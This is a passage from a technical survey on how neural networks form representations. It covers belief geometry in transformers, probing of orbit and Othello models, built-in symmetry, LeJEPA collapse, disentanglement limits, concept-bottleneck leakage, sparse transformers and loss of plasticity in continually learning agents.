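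The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions for the five processes added up to 14. All five together used 12, so the overlap was small. The separation began in the token embeddings, before any attention. The embeddings used about 12 dimensions, with two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

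The output layer may explain part of this preference. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five parts, so each logit only has to be the sum of the logarithms of those five probabilities. The logits therefore vary in at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions, however wide the model is, and a joint belief would not help further.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was weaker in recurrent networks trained on the same prediction task. A simple recurrent network of width 32 used about 10 dimensions, but one of width 64 used about 16, which is still far below the joint figure.

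### When separate beliefs lose information

Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if, once the token is known, the update for each process doesn't depend on the hidden states of the others. Under this condition, called conditional independence, the joint probability of any combination of states starts as a product of separate probabilities and remains one after every update. The processes can still influence each other through the symbols they produce. Shai and colleagues tested a chain in which the symbol from one process changed how the next one behaved. The hidden states were correlated, but each token still determined all five symbols, and the transformer again ended up using about 10 dimensions.

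The condition fails when observations are unreliable. Suppose two hidden coins are each equally likely to show heads or tails, and a report on both is accurate half the time and random otherwise. If the report lists both as heads, each coin has a 75% chance of being heads. Multiplying these separate beliefs gives a 56% chance that both are heads. The correct figure is 62.5%, because the report is reliable about either both coins or neither, a connection that separate beliefs about each coin cannot represent.

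Shai and colleagues created this problem for the transformer by replacing a share of the tokens with random ones. At every noise level, up to 50%, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to 10 dimensions with 5% noise or less, but with 10% or more they gradually spread into additional dimensions as the model learned the correlations. Even at 50% noise, the final pattern was closer to the separate form than to the joint one.

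The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate beliefs, even where these make predictions worse. The results also fit a simpler explanation. Separate beliefs capture most of what is predictable in this data, and gradient descent often learns whatever reduces the error most before it learns finer corrections. Under either explanation, a designer should expect separate beliefs early in training and the correlations later, if at all.

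### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A representation can be excellent for prediction but a poor basis for other tasks. Kepler could predict planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation, F = G m₁m₂/r², gives the force between two bodies from their masses and distance, and applies to many problems besides orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would acquire anything like Newton's law.

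Their transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets in which every answer was a simple function of the planets' true state (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A model that organised its inputs by this state should give similar answers for similar states. This model often gave different answers for similar states, and similar answers for very different ones.

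They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state as input.

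The force test is a little unfair, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass hardly affects the orbit and so can't be inferred from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by providing the force at two points of each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, but the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

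*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours. In the released model, a linear readout of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate coordinates, a model can't work out distances or forces. But the model's predictions were so accurate that it must have had better position information in some less convenient form.

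Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to make the models robust to their own errors. They then varied how many past positions each model could use, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Positions the model can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
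| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, the natural way to predict the next one is to extend the current motion and correct it for gravity. For a short time step Δt, this is roughly

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to all of them, which averages out the noise. The models with longer contexts made better predictions, but restricting the context produced the representation a physicist would want.

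Every orbit in this dataset had the same sun, so two positions were enough for either model to determine both the whole ellipse and the force. Context length changed which of the two the network represented in a convenient format. Liu and colleagues didn't show that the short-context model would apply Newton's law to new tasks, the ability the earlier test had measured.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained five kinds of network on lists of moves, and all five proposed legal moves at least 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs.

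The network did represent the board. After training on moves, the transformer could learn which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained network. But with only 100 examples to learn from, the model generalised along the distinctions that mattered most for choosing a legal move.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue more broadly that performance is a poor guide to the quality of a representation. They studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Any neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so a researcher can see how the network builds up its output.

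On the website Picbreeder, people repeatedly chose pictures they liked, and an algorithm altered the networks that drew them. One network evolved this way drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it to an ordinary layered network without changing what it computes, then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the neurons looked completely different. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could vary a meaningful property of the picture, but this worked much less well in the trained networks.

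The paper calls the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. It is entangled if independent things interfere, for example if the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have this problem too, and that it harms them most where training data is sparse.

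The skulls are a striking example but weak evidence about large models. The evolved network's structure grew along with its picture, whereas the trained networks had a fixed structure from the start. Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy one, and they suspect that the difference in representation comes more from training towards a single fixed objective than from gradient descent itself. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a follow-up co-authored by Kumar, replaced the human users with AI agents. A skull that the agents evolved also changed smoothly when the researchers altered its network, so human taste doesn't seem to be essential.

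Training on a single picture also doesn't penalize a network for mixing concepts such as the jaw and the eye sockets, because they never vary independently. In the experiments with five hidden processes, each process varied independently across a huge number of sequences, and the network kept them apart without being instructed to. The 2026 paper cites its results as a reason for optimism about learned representations. The two findings are compatible if separation depends on independent variation in the data, which may be missing for many rare concepts in ordinary text.

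### What a probe leaves open

The orbit experiments also show how easily a probe can mislead. Probes recovered both the force and the ellipse from both models with an R² of about 0.9 or more. Someone who probed the long-context model only for the force could have reported that it had largely learned Newtonian mechanics. Activations usually preserve much of the input, and a probe can find anything that correlates with what they preserve. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several descriptions of the state are readable, a probe can't show which one the model uses.

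A probe can also miss errors in how a network uses a property. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They gave a planner the exact state and added noise only to its predictions of the next state. The planner performed worse, even though probes still read the state perfectly.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the same weakness in trained agents. TD-MPC2 learns a model of how its environment changes (the dynamics), along with separate parts that estimate rewards and choose actions. When they removed those parts and planned with the learned dynamics alone, agents that worked from images did far worse on two of three simple tasks, because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model. In a version of the agent trained on 30 tasks, the accuracy of the dynamics was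 unrelated to reward (a rank correlation of −0.11). A capable agent's knowledge of its environment may therefore lie outside the component designed to hold it.

An intervention could help settle which description the orbit models use. In Liu and colleagues' setting, a researcher could shift a model's activations along the probe's direction to raise the represented acceleration by 0.1. The time step is 0.2, so if the model uses this acceleration as Newton's law requires, its next predicted position should move about 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 towards the sun. If the prediction doesn't move, the probe may have found a by-product that the model doesn't use to predict the orbit.

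Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, and the 2024 study of beliefs didn't test whether the transformer uses those beliefs to update its predictions. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features. For the strongest claims, they require an intervention with a measured change in behaviour. Interventions also matter for the skull networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as a case where two networks are equivalent on the observed data but behave differently under intervention.

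### What the data and architecture predict

A designer who knew the process behind the data could have predicted which histories a good predictor must tell apart, because that follows from the mathematics of prediction. The designer could also have calculated that 10 dimensions were enough for five conditionally independent processes, and that noise would make 10 too few. It took an experiment to show that the transformer would learn the separate form even with dimensions to spare, although the form of the output layer was a hint. The effect of a two-step context was fairly predictable, since a model that is given only two positions has little noise to average out and needs the acceleration, or something equivalent, at every step.

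The data and architecture didn't determine where in the network the beliefs would appear, or whether their layout would be linear. The model's near-perfect prediction of orbits also didn't show what it would do with a new task. That depended on which distinctions were easiest for fine-tuning to use, and nobody has a theory that predicts which those will be in a given network.

For ordinary text, designers mostly can't work out even the predictable part of the representation, because nobody can write down the process that generates the text. The experiments on beliefs used processes with only a handful of states. They suggest that the most useful way for designers to influence representations is through the data. If a designer wants a network to represent two properties separately, the training examples should vary them independently, and the tokens should make clear which property changed.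 If the data can't do this, the designer can try to impose the separation through the architecture or the objective.

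## Building a chosen structure into the representation

The firmest way to impose structure on a representation is to choose an architecture that guarantees that structure for every setting of the weights, and therefore for any training data. This works only for fairly simple kinds of structure. Designers can also reward a structure through the training objective or force information through a restricted channel.

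### Symmetry

Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule. Turning the molecule by 90 degrees should turn every force by 90 degrees and change nothing else. A network f is equivariant to a transformation g if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

In the special case of invariance, the output stays the same, as a molecule's energy does when the molecule turns.

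Equivariance restricts the weights of a single linear layer. For example, a layer might take four numbers arranged in a ring and subtract from each number the one before it. It turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, −1, 0). Shifting the input one place gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which the layer turns into (0, 0, 1, −1), the old output shifted one place. An unrestricted layer of this size has 16 weights, but a shift-equivariant one reuses the same 4 at every position. Rotation also restricts the weights. A layer that doubles a point's first coordinate and keeps the second is not rotation-equivariant. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), so when the input is rotated by 90 degrees to (0, 1), the output should be (0, 2), but it is (0, 1). The only rotation-equivariant layers are those that rotate every vector by the same angle and scale it by the same factor, which leaves two free weights instead of four.

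A network that is exactly invariant to a transformation can't distinguish inputs that differ only by that transformation. A rotation-invariant network, for example, can't tell a 6 from a 9, however long it trains, because each is the other turned upside down. This is a serious failure if the network has to read numbers, so designers have to be sure that the symmetry holds for the task.

The main alternative to building in symmetry is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies of its examples. Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry still helps when data and computation are plentiful. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary transformers and equivariant ones, which have symmetry built in, to predict how colliding objects move. The equivariant models had about half the error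 at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. When data was scarce, augmentation made the ordinary models as data-efficient as the equivariant ones, if training went through the data thousands of times. The budgets are idealised, since two models with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that the advantage of building in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on molecular energies and forces, and fitted the error as proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation.

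| Network | Rotational symmetry | γ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Learned | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in | 0.403 | 60% |

Training the plain network on rotated copies, or adding a loss term for symmetry, left its exponent at about 0.14. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not rely on models to learn symmetry. But the last three networks all have the symmetry built in, and their exponents differ from one another far more than those of the first two do. These networks also differ in how much geometric detail they process, such as the angles among four atoms, so much of the gain probably comes from richer geometric features rather than from symmetry itself.

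Results from a strong unconstrained network also weaken their conclusion. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a model that learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. On a standard set of molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. It trained for three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and the total was probably similar. The plain network in the scaling study may have been a poor choice of unconstrained model.

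PET builds in some symmetries. Bigi and colleagues estimate that covering all rotations of an atom's surroundings takes about 20,000 rotated copies, which is feasible with a large dataset. Learning that the order of 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies, or about 10³², so PET ignores their order by design.

Transformers seem well suited to learning rotations. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention compares two points through a product x B yᵀ. If training makes the matrix B a multiple of the identity, this product depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, which rotation doesn't change. Small transformers learned invariance to rotation, shifting and scaling from a few augmented copies of the data, and this invariance extended to larger transformations than those in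 training. The models struggled with transformations that change angles, such as shearing, even with many copies.

Exact symmetry can also limit what a network can represent. Equivariant networks for molecules describe directions with features of increasing angular detail, numbered by an order L, and the computation needed to combine features grows as fast as L⁶. Designers therefore cap L, often at 4 or below. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an atom's neighbours form a perfect octahedron, every directional feature below order 4 cancels to zero, so combining those features cannot recover the missing detail. In tests on slightly disordered gold, equivariant models could fit targets above their cap by combining lower-order features, but on new structures they often did no better than predicting zero.

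A designer can restore symmetry to an unconstrained network f after training by averaging over transformations:

F(x) = the average of g⁻¹·f(g·x) over all g

Transforming x only reorders the terms, so F is exactly equivariant, but computing it requires running f many times. With a finite grid of rotations, the symmetry is approximate. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a small network trained on augmented data failed on a task that an invariant network solved, but it matched the invariant network once the researchers averaged its outputs in this way.

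### Predicting embeddings, and collapse

A training objective favours some representations over others without ruling any out. In joint-embedding prediction, a network embeds two views of the same thing, such as two crops of a photograph, and training rewards it for making one embedding predictable from the other. The network never has to predict pixels, so it can leave out details like the position of each blade of grass. Designers influence what it leaves out by choosing the views. If one view is a recoloured copy of the other, training discourages the network from representing colour.

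The objective has a useless solution, called complete collapse, in which every image gets the same embedding. Prediction is then perfect, but the embedding carries no information. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary but use only some of the available dimensions. Earlier methods prevented collapse with a mixture of tricks, such as having the network predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

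Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace these tricks with a single extra term, which they call SIGReg:

loss = (1 − λ) × (prediction error) + λ × SIGReg

The prediction error is the average squared distance between each view's embedding and the mean embedding of the image's larger crops. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a standard Gaussian distribution. If the projections match that distribution in every direction, the embeddings form an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in all directions. Identical embeddings have no spread, so SIGReg penalizes them heavily.

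Checking only the means, variances and correlations, as the earlier method VICReg does, isn't enough to ensure that a representation is Gaussian. For example, let the first coordinate be a standard Gaussian and the second a copy of it with a random sign. The two are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, but all the points lie on two crossed lines. SIGReg can detect this because the projection onto one diagonal is exactly zero half the time, unlike a Gaussian.

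Without the tricks or SIGReg, the networks collapsed and their accuracy fell to chance. SIGReg prevented this, and a simple classifier on top of a large network's frozen features reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Balestriero and LeCun prove that an isotropic Gaussian minimises the worst-case error over later tasks, assuming designers know nothing about those tasks.

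Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the method and the target. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings that used only 48 of 64 dimensions but scored as more Gaussian under SIGReg than any truly Gaussian batch. Restricting embeddings to 48 dimensions makes their variance differ between directions by about 0.10. The measured variance of 256 true Gaussian samples also fluctuates by about 0.09, so the two are hard to tell apart. Larger batches make this easier, but testing more directions doesn't. Das and Chaudhari made these batches by minimising SIGReg directly, so the result shows that this failure is possible, but not how much it occurs in training. However, the embeddings of trained LeJEPA networks also had far fewer effective dimensions than the space allowed.

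The prediction term also works against the Gaussian target. Shrinking an embedding reduces its prediction error, most of all for ambiguous images, whose views disagree most. These images therefore get shorter embeddings, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian, length is independent of direction. In a test on 100 classes of ImageNet, SIGReg gave 78.9% accuracy. A stricter penalty for the same target gave 80.0%, and dropping the independence requirement raised this to 81.0%. The worst-case proof may be correct but still a poor guide, because the tasks people care about are much more alike than arbitrary ones.

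Neither version determines what any single dimension means. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the distances between them or the shape of a round cloud, so the objective has the same value whichever axes are used.

### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the axes

A representation is disentangled if each of its dimensions corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or brightness. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that learning from unlabelled data can't guarantee a disentangled representation without assumptions about both the model and the data.

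A single rotation gives the core of the proof. Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let a generator G turn them into an image G(z₁, z₂). Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that converts u back into z and then applies G produces exactly the same distribution of images. A representation that is disentangled for one pair of factors mixes the other pair, and someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair generated them, however many images they collect.

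The argument extends to any independent factors with continuous distributions. A suitable function turns each factor into a Gaussian, and after the rotation, the inverse functions restore the original distributions.

In experiments, Locatello and colleagues found that training methods mostly produced the statistical properties they rewarded, but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Greater disentanglement also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. A longer version of their paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

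Extra information can make the factors identifiable, meaning that the data determines them up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Labels are the simplest kind of extra information. If designers know the brightness of some images, they can find that it equals (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and rotate the axes to match.

Designers can use interventions instead of labels to separate the factors. Suppose they have pairs of images that differ only in brightness, by 1 unit. The original factors change by (0, 1), but the same factors rotated by 45 degrees change by (0.71, 0.71). Requiring each intervention to change only one dimension rules out the rotated version.

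Correlations across time can also reveal mixing. Suppose an object's size in a video has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and its brightness has a correlation of 0.1. The size in one frame doesn't help predict the brightness in the next. But the mixture u₁ in one frame and the mixture u₂ in the next have a correlation of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. If size and brightness persisted equally, this correlation would be zero and the test would not detect the mixing.

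These examples involve only rotations, but a generator of arbitrary form allows stranger mixtures, which require stronger assumptions to rule out. The transformers that kept five hidden processes separate without instruction are consistent with the theorem, because their data had structure over time and their architecture favoured some solutions over others.

### Information and concept bottlenecks

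A bottleneck limits what passes from the input to the answer. Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000, which chooses a representation Z of the input X to minimise

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where Y is the answer and β sets how much information about Y is worth. Suppose X consists of three independent random bits and Y equals the first. Storing all three bits scores 3 − β, storing only the first scores 1 − β, and storing nothing scores 0. If β is above 1, the best choice is to store the first bit alone. In the terms that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses, this representation is sufficient, because it keeps everything relevant to Y, and minimal, because it keeps nothing else.

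The objective places no condition on the form of what Z keeps. If the second bit always matched the first, Z could store either, and a designer who wanted the first for a reason could not tell from the score. Concept bottleneck models address this by naming the dimensions. One network predicts human-named concepts from the input, and a second predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

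Designers might require a bird classifier to identify wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. Training penalises errors in these concepts as well as in the answer, so the training data must include concept labels. But people can see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that are wrong.

The main failure is leakage, where the concept values carry information that their names don't suggest. A concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and both 0.91 and 0.99 count as "yes". A network can use 0.91 for one species and 0.99 for another, and so pass on an extra bit while every concept remains correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is male by hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Formally, a concept leaks about the task if

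I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted value and C the true one, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it. Leakage makes corrections unreliable, because replacing 0.91 with 1 also erases the hidden message.

One way to detect leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples, so that they carry no information about the image or the answer, and then retrain the model. If it still predicts well, it must be passing extra information through its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran this test and a related one. The model it proposes showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier model leaked strongly because its second network predicted the answer from continuous concept values.

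A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs by how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts carried than the true ones. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not help it predict the answer.

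Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 limits how much information it can carry. Ten such concepts can carry at most ten bits, though a network can still use them to encode unintended information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage is weaker with binary values but still occurs. A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two equally common species share every listed concept, a model without leakage can do no better than guess between them.

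### Sparse weights

Designers can also restrict a network's connections without specifying what information they carry. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models in which most of the weights had to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still do a given simple task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with comparable prediction error. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task, so the model relied on it.

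A network with mostly zero weights can store and compute less than an ordinary one of the same width, so it has to be larger to predict equally well. Comparing models with equal error therefore doesn't show that greater sparsity reduces ability at a fixed size. The OpenAI team also trained sparse models jointly with existing ordinary ones, using linear maps to translate between their activations. This might make an ordinary model easier to understand without replacing it.

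*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. Sparsity makes a representation easier to read, but designers still don't choose which features it contains.

### Constraint or flexibility

The case for building in a constraint is strongest when the property it enforces always holds, is easy to build in and would take too many examples to learn. One such property is that the order in which atoms are listed does not affect the correct answer. Enforcing it excludes only wrong answers, so it is compatible with the view that an architecture should be as expressive as trainability allows. The constraint also holds on inputs unlike any in training, whereas designers would have to check a learned property again on those inputs.

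The case for a flexible model is stronger when enforcing a property exactly takes a lot of resources or when the model can learn the property in training. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that exactly equivariant models often need careful tuning, and that researchers increasingly relax or drop the constraint, especially for molecules. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, a review by Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), calls the question an ongoing debate and adds that the gains in data efficiency often disappear when researchers account for the extra parameters in equivariant models. For rotations, a designer with plenty of data can reasonably choose an equivariant or a flexible model, and averaging over rotations at test time recovers most of the symmetry that a flexible model did not learn in training.

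Strictly limiting a model to human-named concepts is harder to justify, because nobody can list every property that a good answer depends on. A strict bottleneck therefore loses accuracy, but if it is loosened, other information can leak into the values of the named concepts. Some designs add a second, unnamed channel from the input to the answer. This removes the guarantee that answers depend only on the named concepts, but designers can delete the channel and measure how much the answers change. That is harder to do when the same information is hidden in the value of a concept called "young".

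## Capacity in agents that keep learning or change themselves

Developers usually freeze a network's weights before they release it. If an agent keeps training instead, its ability to form new representations can decline, even though its architecture stays the same. If it can also change its architecture, the range of models it can reach may become too large for the data it has to learn from.

Reinforcement learning is the main way to train an agent through experience. The agent acts, receives a reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its policy to earn more. Learning this way strains the agent's representations because its behaviour determines what data it gets. A robot that learns to walk reaches states it never saw while it was falling over, and it must then represent distinctions that didn't matter before. If an agent choosing between two doors settles on one too early, it gets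 no more data about the other.

### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things, caused by earlier training. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. Psychologists demonstrated loss of plasticity around 2000, and *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed how severe it can be in modern networks.

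Researchers trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart after training on 1,200 labelled pictures. The classifier got up to 88% of new pictures right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a linear classifier, and with some settings it did worse.

They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

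Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units during training. It scores each unit by the size of its activation times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the output. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation kept both the image classifiers and the walking robot learning, although the robot also needed a small penalty on large weights.

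### Inactive units, falling rank and growing weights

In the networks that lost plasticity, many units became inactive, the activations varied in fewer dimensions (a fall in rank), and the weights often grew larger. Each of these changes can slow learning.

If a ReLU unit's input is negative on every example, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes its incoming weights and the unit stays inactive. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent also cannot make duplicate units differ. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights have identical activations and receive identical gradients, so every update leaves them identical. A layer of 1,000 units in 500 such pairs can learn only what a layer of 500 units could.

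However, exact duplicates are easy to separate. In simple networks, a single update with random noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. Joudaki and colleagues also argue that compressing features into few dimensions, which helps a network generalise on a fixed task, pushes it towards these traps. Large networks are trainable because they prefer simple solutions, and this same preference may therefore make it harder to retrain them.

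Falling rank matters because gradient descent corrects errors at very different speeds in different directions. For a network whose features stay nearly fixed, the share of an error left after K steps is

(1 − ηλ)^K

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the weights can affect the output in that direction. With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, almost none of the error remains if λ = 1, but 90% remains if λ = 0.01. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that long training leaves fewer and fewer directions with a useful λ. Networks with fewer of them at the start of a task reached lower accuracy on it.

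Growing weights slow learning in networks with normalisation layers. As *SingularClip* (2026) explains, multiplying some of the weights in such a network by a constant doesn't change its output, so only their direction matters. If those weights become ten times as large, an update of the same size turns them only about a tenth as far.

None of these symptoms reliably measures plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that inactive units receive no gradient, so a penalty on large weights shrinks their weights unopposed. Small weights can therefore indicate that much of the network is inactive.

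The remedies are also less settled than the 2024 results suggested. Dohare and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights preserved plasticity over at least 5,000 image tasks, and that continual backpropagation fully preserved it when a network had to learn more and more classes. Prakash and colleagues tested both remedies on versions of the same problems, and each failed on the problem where it had worked before. Their own method, which combines the weight penalty with a reward for high rank, worked on all four of their problems, while rewarding high rank alone failed on all four. Differences in tuning might explain the conflict, and designers should probably test a remedy on their own task instead of relying on either paper's results.

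### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. At intervals they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Practice on other languages helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before this happened was roughly

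T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table. A model ten times as large therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are extrapolations, since the largest model they trained had 314 million.

The changes were small, often a percent or two, and were measured against the same model after its first cycle, so a model in decline might still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained one. But the decline doesn't depend on sudden changes of task, because small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined. This complicates the finding in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

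The usual symptoms didn't track the decline in learning. In the model with 106 million parameters, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got slower. Of the three models examined closely, the one with 12 million parameters declined most, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

Too much of one kind of training can also hamper the next. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language models often improve little from reinforcement learning after excessive supervised fine-tuning. These models had become overconfident about which token comes next. Presumably they then tried few alternatives, leaving reinforcement learning with little varied experience to learn from.

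### Goal-reaching agents with up to 1,024 layers

Most reinforcement learning agents that work from a list of measurements, such as joint angles, use networks with only 2 to 5 layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper networks to reach goals in simulation. As depth increased, performance often jumped at a certain point and the agents began to behave differently. The table shows what a simulated humanoid did.

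| Layers | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 4 | Falls or throws itself towards the goal |
| 16 | Walks upright to the goal |
| 64 | Struggles at a wall in a maze and collapses |
| 256 | Vaults the wall, or sits on it and wriggles across |

Performance in the maze was still improving at 1,024 layers. Only the critic, the part that evaluates actions, was that deep. The part that chooses actions stayed at 512 layers because training became unstable when it was deeper.

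The training method was contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a critic embeds a state and action as one vector and a possible goal as another. The critic is trained with the InfoNCE objective to distinguish a state the agent later reached from states on other trajectories. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. Every trajectory provides training examples, even if the agent never reaches its assigned goal.

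Depth didn't help with every method. Temporal-difference methods, which train a network to match its own later predictions, gained nothing beyond 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Contrastive agents also gained little from depth when they learned from a fixed dataset instead of their own experience.

Adding width helped less than adding depth. On the humanoid task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 2,048 units, although the wider network had many times more parameters. The deeper networks also seem to have learned better representations. In a maze, a 4-layer critic rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while a 64-layer critic rated them by the path around it.

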